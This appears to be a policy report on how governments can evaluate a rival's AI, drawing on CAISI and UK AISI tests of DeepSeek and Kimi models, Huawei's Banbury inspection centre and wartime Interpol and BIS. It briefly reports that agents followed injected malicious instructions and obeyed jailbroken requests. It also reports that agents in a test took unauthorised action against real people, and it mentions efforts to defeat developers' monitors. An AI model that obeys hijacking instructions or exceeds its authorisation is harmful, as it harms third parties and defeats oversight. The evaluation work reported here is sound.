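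In principle, a neutral inspector could avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had kept its promise. For AI, this might be a secretariat that runs both countries' tests and shares only the scores. Coe and Vaynman warn that each side would have to trust the inspector to report cheating by the other and to keep the other side's spies out. A shared body with Chinese and American staff would have trouble earning either kind of trust.

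### How the United States shared nuclear locks

In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These locks prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and both countries would be safer if neither could fire one by accident. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the simplicity of the early locks also mattered, because American experts could explain them without revealing how the weapons worked.

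More complex devices are harder to share, because an engineer may have to discuss the weapon's design to explain the lock. Much of the knowledge is also unwritten practical experience. Ding argues that sharing such technology therefore depends on scientists from both countries having already worked together. In the 1990s, China asked for help with locks for its own weapons, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. Contacts between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories broke down at the end of that decade, amid American allegations that China had stolen nuclear secrets.

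Cooperation on less sensitive nuclear topics had a longer history. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China was a latecomer to the field in the 1970s and eager to learn, and that the United States, which led the field, wanted to resume work that the Chinese revolution had interrupted in 1949. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, later helped run a Stanford programme with Chinese experts, held from 2014 to 2020, that included work on protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, write that the programme built on long relationships between scientists in the two countries.

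This supports Ding's point about personal ties, although the evidence comes from people who took part and the work did not involve nuclear weapon designs. The relationships between experts survived, but they did not keep the governments working together. About ten years ago the two countries jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation in this field. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue.

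AI researchers already have some of the personal ties that Ding considers necessary. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers and has stayed ahead since, though Americans still write most of their papers without foreign co-authors. Disputes such as the one over NeurIPS could weaken these ties before governments need them.

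The comparison with nuclear locks is imperfect because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas many AI safety techniques also make a model more useful. RAND, which discusses the same case, suggests it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation with China and keep to topics such as risk management procedures or incident reporting. That advice is consistent with Bucknall and colleagues' view on protocols, but it would rule out the joint verification research that they also consider suitable. The case for sharing is strongest when a safety idea is simple and protects both sides. For example, an American institute could tell a Chinese developer that its model's safeguards fail in Swahili without explaining how American companies train theirs to work.

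## Can a rival's technology be evaluated without trusting the rival?

American and British institutes already test Chinese open-weight models, which they can do without the developers' help. If a rival's technology is secret, a government can make inspection a condition of using it. Britain did this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, and for years the company paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where staff cleared by the British government looked for faults in its products.

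### CAISI's first tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI began with DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss). It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

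The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model matched V3.1's performance at a 35 per cent lower cost on average.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In a simulated environment, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and then exposed them to malicious instructions. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These results matter as much to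 Chinese companies that build agents on DeepSeek's models as to American companies that do so.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a new open-weight model from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, on eight benchmarks. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, especially in hacking and mathematics. The scores are more mixed. On one hacking benchmark, Cybench, Kimi and V3.1 both solved 40 per cent of the tasks, far below GPT-5's 73.5 per cent. On another, CVE-Bench, Kimi scored 50.5 per cent to V3.1's 36.7, and it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. Because CAISI published the scores, readers can use them to argue that "modest" understates the improvement.

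CAISI also measured how often the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic, so an evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of the effect.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

In its best-known estimate, published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months. The table gives the percentage of tasks that V4 Pro and two American models solved on each of the nine benchmarks.

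| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from part of the test) |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 |
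| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks. It was 33 to 39 points behind on the other three, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges from a platform run by Arizona State University. PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 set contains reasoning puzzles that only a few outside organisations may have seen.

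To combine the scores, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. The chance that a model solves a task is:

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. CAISI's software finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, each with a margin of error of 28 points. GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were therefore about 12 times V4 Pro's.

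CAISI then estimated how far V4 Pro lagged by finding the American model closest to it in ability, which was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. The estimated lag depends on how CAISI weighted the benchmarks. It weighted each field equally, then split that weight equally among the field's benchmarks. If it had used only these nine benchmarks, the three on which V4 Pro did badly would have counted for half the total. The full calculation used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, so the actual share was probably different, but a suite with more mathematics and less hacking would have produced a shorter lag.

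Other estimates are similar or somewhat lower. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), which also cited estimates of about seven months for China as a whole. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked only at hacking. V4 Pro performed about as well on 70 short tasks as a closed model released five months before it, but did worse on a longer simulated attack than a model released seven months before it. The study also found that the gap between open and closed models in hacking had narrowed since 2025, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

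None of this required DeepSeek's help. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly. Without that check, DeepSeek could have blamed a poor result on the testers. CAISI also had to limit how much text the model could process on each agent task. In separate research, UK AISI has found that raising such limits changes agents' measured ability.

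### Private tests and a mandate to compete

DeepSeek cannot check its PortBench score because CAISI has not released the questions. DeepSeek could also reasonably ask whether CAISI chose tests that American models do well on. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. It also plans to publish a detailed description of PortBench.

Keeping questions private stops a model from learning them in training. V4 Pro scored well on well-known tests and poorly on unfamiliar ones, as it would if it had seen the public tests in training. But tests biased towards American models could produce the same pattern. The scores alone do not show which explanation is right, though an outside auditor who read the questions in confidence might be able to tell.

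V4 Pro scored low on three tests, and PortBench is the only one of them that CAISI both built and keeps secret. The hacking challenges come from a university platform. The reasoning puzzles belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, an independent organisation, so V4 Pro's 33-point deficit on them is harder to attribute to CAISI's choice of questions.

CAISI's mandate is a more serious problem for its credibility. Besides testing models for dangers, it must assess "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It is also American industry's main contact in the government for AI testing. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese official could fairly ask whether CAISI would have published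 a different result as readily.

CAISI has published some findings that conflict with Lutnick's message. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks it compared. It also reported that Kimi beat GPT-5 in mathematics. More importantly, anyone can download the Chinese models and repeat the public tests, so CAISI would risk embarrassment if it misreported those scores. Being able to repeat the tests offers less protection against a biased choice of what to measure. For example, CAISI chose to count agreement with the Chinese government's narratives as a shortcoming.

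### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched its next major model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Until then, outsiders could use the model but could not inspect, modify or run it themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The British and American institutes published their joint findings on 23 July, four days before the weights were due, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

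There is no public evidence that Moonshot gave the institutes special access. They described none, and wrote only that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had led them to run a limited selection of tests. Shortly before, UK AISI had said it would test K3 the same way as other open models once Moonshot released the weights, which suggests that it did not yet have them. Moonshot sells access to K3 through an API, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes most likely used an API of this kind, as any customer could.

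One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32.2 per cent, ahead of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 at 24.4 per cent but far behind the leading American models, which averaged 76.2 per cent. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the American models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

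The institutes also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results do not show how K3 would do against a well-protected company.

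The American models were tested with their system-level safeguards switched off, while K3 was tested with whatever safeguards Moonshot had left in place. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so they probably don't explain much of the gap. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than the other models' because it came from ExploitBench alone.

Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models in the comparison were unnamed. This makes the result harder to check from China than from Washington. A Chinese institute can run ExploitBench on K3 to see whether it scores 32 per cent, but it can't repeat the tests of the American models because it does not know which ones were used and could not get them with the safeguards off.

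If the testers used Moonshot's servers, the company could have seen the tasks. That would matter little for ExploitBench but more for a simulated network that UK AISI had designed for its own use. Moonshot released K3's weights and a technical report in late July, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). As of 26 October, UK AISI's public list of its work did not include a fuller test of K3.

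### What outsiders cannot see

CAISI's eight-month estimate compares public releases, and the gap between the best models inside Chinese and American laboratories could be longer or shorter. Outside testers may also miss some of what a released model can do. UK AISI acknowledged that its figures probably underestimate open models slightly, because it did not try to tune its methods to them. A criminal group or an intelligence agency with more time might draw more capability from the same weights.

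Testing V4 also cannot show which chips DeepSeek trained it on. American officials say the company used Nvidia chips smuggled into China, and V4's technical report does not name the chips. The Decoder suggested that the weak results of Moonshot's K3 in hacking and mathematics, alongside strong ones on popular benchmarks, could be a sign of distillation from American models. They could equally mean that Moonshot put less effort into those subjects. An investigator would need Moonshot's training records, or an American company's records of who used its model, to determine which explanation is correct.

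Accidents inside a laboratory are just as hard to detect from outside. UK AISI had one this year, when AI agents in a routine hacking test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It disclosed the incident and later published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved that way. Someone testing a copy of the model might have found the tendency, but would not have learned that it had already caused an incident. If a Chinese laboratory had a similar accident and kept quiet, foreign testers could study its published models for months without finding out.

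They would also struggle to tell whether the laboratory had fixed the cause. UK AISI has much closer access to some Western developers. It has tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, and tried to defeat the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems. All of this requires the developers' cooperation, which DeepSeek and Moonshot do not have to give when they publish weights.

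### Huawei's centre in Oxfordshire

Britain got much deeper access to Huawei's technology because the company wanted to keep selling it there. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government. Huawei's equipment was already in British phone and internet networks, and officials wanted to know whether an attacker could use it to spy on calls or shut a network down.

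The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary and worked within a budget agreed with the company. But the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) shows that Huawei could not simply send people it trusted, because staff needed Developed Vetting, the security clearance that Britain's intelligence services require of their own employees. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. Three recruits failed the checks in 2017 and one in 2018, and all four had to leave. By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, counting those who had accepted a job offer.

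GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of the centre's senior managers. GCHQ's cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), approved the yearly programme of evaluations. From 2014 an oversight board reviewed the work and reported to the prime minister's National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members were officials and people from the telecoms industry. The board aimed for consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed, so Huawei could not block a finding.

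An inspector on the company's payroll has a conflict of interest. The board tried to address this by hiring the accounting firm Ernst & Young, at the government's expense, to check each year whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered. The auditors examined budgets, hiring, purchasing and the reporting of results. They found no major concerns in the audits for 2017 and 2018, although four hardware requests in 2017 had taken longer than the agreed 12 weeks. The NCSC separately assessed the inspectors' skills and rated them world-class.

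Huawei also had secrets to protect. When the centre moved in 2018, British security teams checked that the new building met the government's security needs, and Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all the company's source code. Few arrangements between a Western government and a Chinese company have gone this far to satisfy both sides.

### Matching the code to the product

People write and read programs as source code. Other software must translate that code into a file of machine instructions, called a binary, before a phone mast or router can run it. An inspector can learn about the equipment from source code only if the binary inside came from that code. The British therefore wanted the centre to build the software itself and confirm that the result was equivalent to what Huawei supplied to customers.

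The effort went badly from the start because Huawei's headquarters had been sending Banbury only part of the source code in its internal stores. Huawei agreed to deliver everything again and finished in 2017, three months early. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. Huawei's engineers then found that they could not reliably reproduce their own software either. Working with the centre, they reproduced one of four trial products, but British operators could not use that version because it depended on other software that was not available in their networks.

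Huawei sent new versions of the remaining three during 2018, but the centre had not finished checking them by the end of the year. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) attributes the delay to how Huawei assembled its software. The computers it used still contained leftovers from earlier jobs, some tools were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some could produce different results from the same code. The centre and the NCSC decided that Huawei should redesign the whole process before anyone spent more effort on the comparison.

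After eight years of inspections, British officials still could not be confident that the code they had examined was the code running in British networks. Nothing in the reports suggests that Huawei was hiding a second version. Its disorganized software development was enough to prevent officials from confirming the match, and would also have made a deliberate substitution harder to detect.

### "Limited assurance"

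The HCSEC Oversight Board's confidence fell as the centre learned more. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board told the National Security Adviser that the risks from Huawei's equipment were "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 it could offer "only limited assurance". It repeated that verdict in 2019 and added that Huawei had made no material progress on the earlier problems.

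The centre evaluated 39 products in 2018, up from 27 the year before, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. The total rose roughly in line with the number of evaluations, so it does not show that the software was getting worse. But the software was not getting better either, and newer versions still had some serious flaws that the centre had already reported. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and weak encryption. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software, which the board described as an initial budget for activities the company had not yet specified.

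The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. In a statement from its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, Huawei (2019) claimed that the report confirmed there were no backdoors in its equipment. That goes too far, because the board was only giving the NCSC's opinion about the origin of known flaws. The centre could not match the code to the product, so it could not rule out a backdoor. Chinese spies or anyone else can also exploit flaws that nobody planted.

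Huawei's openness harmed the company. The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) called the British government's report the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's products by any government, and said that it strengthened the American case against the company. Britain published no similar reports on Ericsson or Nokia, Huawei's European competitors, so readers could not tell how much better their software was. A developer considering a similar centre for its AI models would notice that Huawei let inspectors in and then had its faults made public.

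The NCSC, however, saw finding so many flaws as a sign that the system was working. Without the centre, operators would have run the same faulty software and known less about it. That knowledge also let the board give at least limited assurance, because officials understood the defects well enough to tell Huawei what to fix in an emergency.

### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

In January 2020, after two "limited assurance" reports, the British government decided that Huawei could still supply some 5G equipment. It kept the company out of the most sensitive parts of the networks and capped its share of the rest at 35 per cent. In July the government reversed the decision. IT World Canada reported that operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December. They had until the end of 2027 to remove the equipment already in their networks.

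The centre had not discovered a backdoor in the meantime, and US sanctions explain the timing of the ban better than anything it found. In May 2020, a year after putting Huawei on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules so that chipmakers around the world needed a licence to use American technology to make Huawei's own chip designs. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around chips from other suppliers, which meant British officials could no longer be confident of managing the security of its future equipment. American officials and many Conservative MPs had also been pressing for a ban, but it is hard to know how much this contributed.

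The centre's reports covered existing equipment, so they could not show how secure a redesigned product would be. The board had warned in 2019 that products new to Britain would be harder to manage. As IT World Canada pointed out, the reports also did not address whether the Chinese government might one day order Huawei to help it. More inspections of source code would not have answered that question, so a government that fears such orders can accept every technical finding and still want the equipment removed.

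The inspections continued after the ban because the old equipment stayed in use. The board again gave only limited assurance in its 2020 report, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) noted real progress during 2020 in matching code to products and replacing outdated components, but no overall improvement in software quality. By then, even a much better report could not have reversed the ban unless the government also changed its mind about the supply of chips.

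A centre like Banbury could give a foreign government information about a Chinese AI developer that it could not get from published weights, if the agreement covered unreleased models, training records and accident reports. Confirming that the inspected model is the one in use would be simple for an open-weight model, because anyone can compare the file the inspectors tested with the one users download. It would be harder for a closed model, because the developer could change the version on its servers the day after the inspectors approved it. The inspectors would also need a way to check those servers, some of which would probably be in China.

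## What happened when a hostile government took over an international body?

Britain kept final authority over the Huawei centre, even though Huawei paid for it. By contrast, the members of the International Criminal Police Commission (ICPC), now called Interpol, lost control of it when Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. Nazi officials then ran the ICPC until 1945, which makes it a rare example of an international body under full hostile control. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which belongs to central banks, had directors from both sides during the Second World War. Germany never took over the BIS but still benefited from it.

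Police officials founded the ICPC in Vienna in 1923 to help each other with crimes that crossed borders. It had no officers who could make arrests. Its headquarters passed information between national police forces and published a periodical with notices about fugitives. By 1940 it represented more than 40 states. In *The Logic of Nazification*, Deflem (2002) reconstructed the takeover from police journals, German records and more than 1,700 pages of FBI files.

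### How the presidency came to depend on Vienna

In May 1934 Antonio Pizzuto of the Italian police proposed that the ICPC's presidency belong permanently to the Vienna police. The members agreed, and the city's police president, Michael Skubl, became president of the ICPC. From then on, whoever chose the head of the Vienna police also chose the head of the ICPC. This was convenient while Austria was independent, because the headquarters was already in Vienna.

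Nazi police officials first attended an ICPC meeting in 1935, in Copenhagen. Shortly beforehand, one of them, Kurt Daluege, had told a German police magazine that the ICPC was not political. The members elected him a vice-president. At the next meeting, in Belgrade, the German delegates presented Nazi principles of policing and abstained on resolutions about working with the League of Nations, which Germany had left.

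At their 1937 meeting in London, the members confirmed the link with Vienna by agreeing that the head of the city's police would hold the presidency until 1942. An Italian delegate again made the proposal. Italy and Germany were allies by then, and Deflem thinks German officials may have suggested the idea at a meeting between the two countries' police. But he found no direct evidence of German pressure, and no Nazi police attended the London meeting. The 1934 decision is even harder to attribute to Germany, because Mussolini was still defending Austrian independence against it. The members may have adopted a bad rule without German pressure, and Germany later exploited it.

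### From Skubl to Heydrich

German troops entered Austria on 12 March 1938. At noon that day, officials called Skubl to the federal chancellery and told him that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the German police, demanded his resignation. They arrested him, and he remained a prisoner until Allied forces freed him in 1945. In April Otto Steinhäusl, the new police president of Vienna, became president of the ICPC under the rule agreed in London. The Nazis trusted Steinhäusl and expected him to serve only briefly because he had tuberculosis.

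The members met in Bucharest later that year. Their only unanimous decision was to hold the next meeting in Berlin, but the organisers postponed it and then cancelled it because of the war. So when Steinhäusl died in June 1940, members had no meeting at which to discuss his successor.

Oskar Dressler, secretary general since 1923, had kept his job by cooperating with the new leadership. He wrote to all members that he and other police officials, including the Nazis Arthur Nebe and Karl Zindel, had decided to ask Reinhard Heydrich, the chief of the German Security Police, to become president. Heydrich was later one of the main organisers of the Holocaust.

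Twenty-seven police officials from 15 states reportedly agreed to the motion. It needed two-thirds of the members, and the body had more than 40, so 15 states were far short. The leadership closed the gap by leaving out the countries it could not contact and by not treating abstentions as votes against the motion. Fifteen votes are two-thirds of at most 22, so if each state had one vote and abstentions were left out of the count, the leadership must have disregarded at least 18 members.

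On 24 August Heydrich informed the members that his candidacy had "passed unanimously" and that the headquarters would now be in Berlin. Interpol's *Our history* dates the move to 1941. The ICPC's new headquarters was part of the German criminal police, which Nebe ran. After Heydrich died in June 1942, Nebe filled in for him. Ernst Kaltenbrunner took over in 1943 because he had become chief of the Security Police, and he too assured the members that this followed the statutes.

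The Nazis took such care over the rules because they could not simply absorb the ICPC as they had absorbed German institutions. An international police organisation was of little use to them unless foreign police forces still appeared to belong to it.

### Why the FBI stayed until December 1941

The FBI formally joined in June 1938, three months after the annexation. Some writers have taken this as proof that it knowingly joined a Nazi organisation. Deflem rejects that view because the FBI had decided to join the previous year, when an assistant director attended the London meeting and recommended membership, and Director J. Edgar Hoover agreed. The FBI then needed money and permission from Congress. The bills arrived there in April and May 1938, and President Roosevelt signed the authorisation on 10 June.

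The FBI treated membership in the ICPC as a practical matter. Its delegate in London had noticed political hostility among the Europeans, but his superiors were more concerned about the cost of joining. In March 1939 the State Department asked whether the German government had taken over the ICPC. Hoover first called it an "independent entity" but soon agreed that it had acquired a "distinctly Austro-German atmosphere".

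That spring the ICPC asked the FBI for copies of American passport forms, valid and cancelled. The request followed a resolution at the London meeting that endorsed refusing or withdrawing passports to fight crime. Hoover would not send individual passport records. He replied that American law set the punishments for criminals and did not normally add the loss of a passport.

The FBI's leaders considered ending contact with the ICPC only after they received a letter from a Berlin address. On 4 December 1941, three days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Hoover ordered his staff to send the ICPC nothing more. Membership had not mattered much to the FBI, which already exchanged fingerprints with foreign police forces through its own system and had cooperated less with the ICPC after joining than before. The FBI would have lost little by leaving, but it had no urgent reason to decide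 because staying seemed to do little harm.

Hoover's order stopped the flow of American information, but the United States did not formally leave the ICPC, because nobody reversed the law that authorised membership. The ICPC's journal still listed the country among recent members in 1943, and the headquarters kept sending wanted notices to the FBI after Germany and the United States were at war. In a book published that year, Dressler claimed that 21 countries, including Britain and the United States, were still cooperating with Berlin.

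### What Germany gained from the ICPC

Deflem concludes that the Nazis gained mainly the illusion that the ICPC had continued. Its headquarters had fewer than 4,000 case files before the war and about 18,000 by the end, but the police forces of occupied Europe had far larger collections that the Germans could use directly. The journal still appeared regularly but consisted mostly of general articles and administrative notices by Nazi officials and their sympathisers. An internal German memo from May 1944 recommended keeping as many countries as possible in the ICPC, because the participation of enemy states might help Germany get better peace terms.

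Simon Wiesenthal, who tracked down Nazi criminals after the war, said the Nazis used the files to find criminals they could force to inform on Jews or to forge foreign banknotes in a concentration camp. Deflem thinks the headquarters was probably not of much practical use to the Nazis. Both claims are hard to test because nobody knows what happened to all the files. The US Army found records of 18,000 criminals in Berlin in August 1945, but according to other accounts, officials hid some of the files or Soviet troops took them to Moscow.

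Research on the persecution of Roma complicates Deflem's conclusion. Kurda (2024), in *The Evolution of International Policing against "Gypsies" in Central Europe*, shows that ICPC members began planning an international register of people the police called "Gypsies" in 1931. These included Roma, Sinti and others who travelled for a living. The register opened in Vienna in 1936, two years before the takeover, and included photographs, fingerprints, criminal records and family trees. Austria and Czechoslovakia were among its main supporters. At the 1935 meeting, delegates had also recommended that other countries adopt Germany's practice of imprisoning people without trial.

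The new leadership tried to expand the register. In March 1939 Zindel asked members to send more data and set up their own registers. Several countries, including Britain, Denmark and Switzerland, answered that the subject no longer mattered to them. In December 1942 Himmler ordered the deportation of many Roma to Auschwitz.

Kurda argues that the ICPC's surveillance "eased the way" to this genocide, though she found no conclusive evidence that the ICPC took part in it. By 1942 the German police had about 30,000 files on Roma, more than all the ICPC's files combined, so they could have found most of their victims in Germany without its help. Its importance in other countries is less clear. Kurda cites a 1944 wanted notice to show that the ICPC was still working, but the notice concerned a suspected fraudster in Prague, which Germany occupied, so it does not show that police in independent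 countries were still helping.

Both accounts can be true. The Nazis seem to have added little to what the ICPC could do, but its members had already built a dangerous tool and accepted some of the ideas behind it. Members of an AI testing body could make the same mistake if they collected unpublished software flaws or attack methods while relations were good, because later leaders would inherit the collection.

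### The Czechoslovak gold

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) opened in Basel, Switzerland, in 1930 to handle the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. Germany stopped paying them within two years, and the BIS became a bank and meeting place for central banks. It had no gold vault, so other central banks, including the Bank of England, stored gold for it in accounts under its name.

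In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the Czechoslovak national bank instructed the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to transfer gold from its account in London to an account belonging to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. According to the BIS's *Note on gold operations involving the Bank for International Settlements* (1997), the BIS obeyed and moved 1,845 bars weighing 23.1 tonnes on 22 March, and the Reichsbank had emptied its account by the end of the month.

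The BIS says it later emerged that the Czechoslovak bank had given the order under duress. Because the order came from the account's owner, the BIS could treat it as ordinary business, but the timing was an obvious warning. Hansard records a British MP saying in a later parliamentary debate that the transfer of £6 million in gold had made him and his colleagues suspicious of the BIS.

Recovering the gold was much harder than transferring it. Michalek writes in *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold* that Czechoslovakia lost more than 45 tonnes of reserves in 1939 and 1940. After the war, the Allies recognised its claim to a share of the gold they had recovered. But American pressure blocked delivery, and Czechoslovakia did not receive its share until 1982.

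### Directors from both sides

When war began in September 1939, the BIS suspended board meetings and put any necessary decisions to the directors by letter. It also sent its members a code of conduct, quoted in BIS's *Introductory note on the Bank for International Settlements, 1930-1945* (1997). The bank promised to carry out only operations that were "above reproach" to belligerents and neutrals alike. In particular, it would not do business for a country's central bank in an enemy country's market or currency.

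Thomas McKittrick, an American, was president of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) from 1940 to 1946, even though the United States and Germany were at war from December 1941. The BIS archives include letters between its general manager, Roger Auboin, and the governor of the Bank of France, and between Auboin's assistant, Paul Hechler, and the Reichsbank.

Hansard's *Bank for International Settlements* lists the bank's 16 directors in 1942. Three were German, two Italian and two Japanese. Another five were French, Belgian or Dutch, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir Kingsley Wood, presumed that all five lived under German occupation or in Vichy France (Hansard, 1942). That left two Britons, a Swede and a Swiss whom the Axis powers could not easily pressure. Wood also estimated that enemy holders had originally subscribed about half of the bank's shares (Hansard, 1942).

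The board of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) did not meet, though a normal meeting could have given Germany and its allies control. Wood told Parliament that the running of the bank was "wholly" in McKittrick's hands (Hansard, 1942). Two years earlier, he had said that the enemy gained no advantage from Britain's membership (Hansard, 1940). The Bank of England kept its place but did no new business with the BIS.

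### The looted gold

Wood was wrong about the advantage, at least in the BIS's own dealings with Germany. At the start of the war, more than half of the BIS's assets were German investments it had made in the early 1930s under the reparations scheme. The Reichsbank continued to pay interest on them, much of it in gold. The code of conduct did not prevent this, because a payment from Germany to the BIS did not involve an enemy's market. The BIS kept receiving income, and the Reichsbank could use stolen gold to pay a respectable creditor.

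The Reichsbank delivered 13,542 kilograms of gold to the BIS during the war. Allied investigators later compared the BIS's records with captured German ones and found that 3,738 kilograms, more than a quarter of the total, came from the central banks of the Netherlands, Belgium and Italy. The Prussian Mint had melted down much of it and stamped the new bars with pre-war dates.

Because of these false dates, the BIS could not have recognised the gold as looted by looking at it. But the bank's managers knew that Germany had occupied countries with large reserves. According to *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, McKittrick maintained that Belgium's looted gold was still in the Reichsbank's vaults. In June 1945, US Treasury investigators gathered evidence in Germany that the BIS had received remelted looted gold.

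The figures come from the BIS itself. In 1997 the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand checked them against the bank's archives and confirmed the total, but gave no opinion on the background to the transactions. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much gold the BIS received than of what its managers suspected.

The BIS also had to decide who could collect the dividends of members under occupation. It blocked payments to the central banks of Norway, Greece, Yugoslavia and the three Baltic states. But from 1941 to 1944 it paid the Dutch central bank's dividend through the Reichsbank, deducting the amount from the interest the Reichsbank owed it, and it did the same for the central bank in occupied Bohemia and Moravia. An occupied member could formally remain a shareholder while its occupier handled the dividends.

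### Why the BIS survived

In July 1944 the Allied conference at Bretton Woods, which created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, called for the abolition of the BIS "at the earliest possible moment". According to the BIS, the delegates thought it would have no useful role once the two new institutions were operating. Its wartime record must also have counted against it. When McKittrick wrote to the Allied finance ministers in May 1945 to defend his conduct, the US Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, refused to reply.

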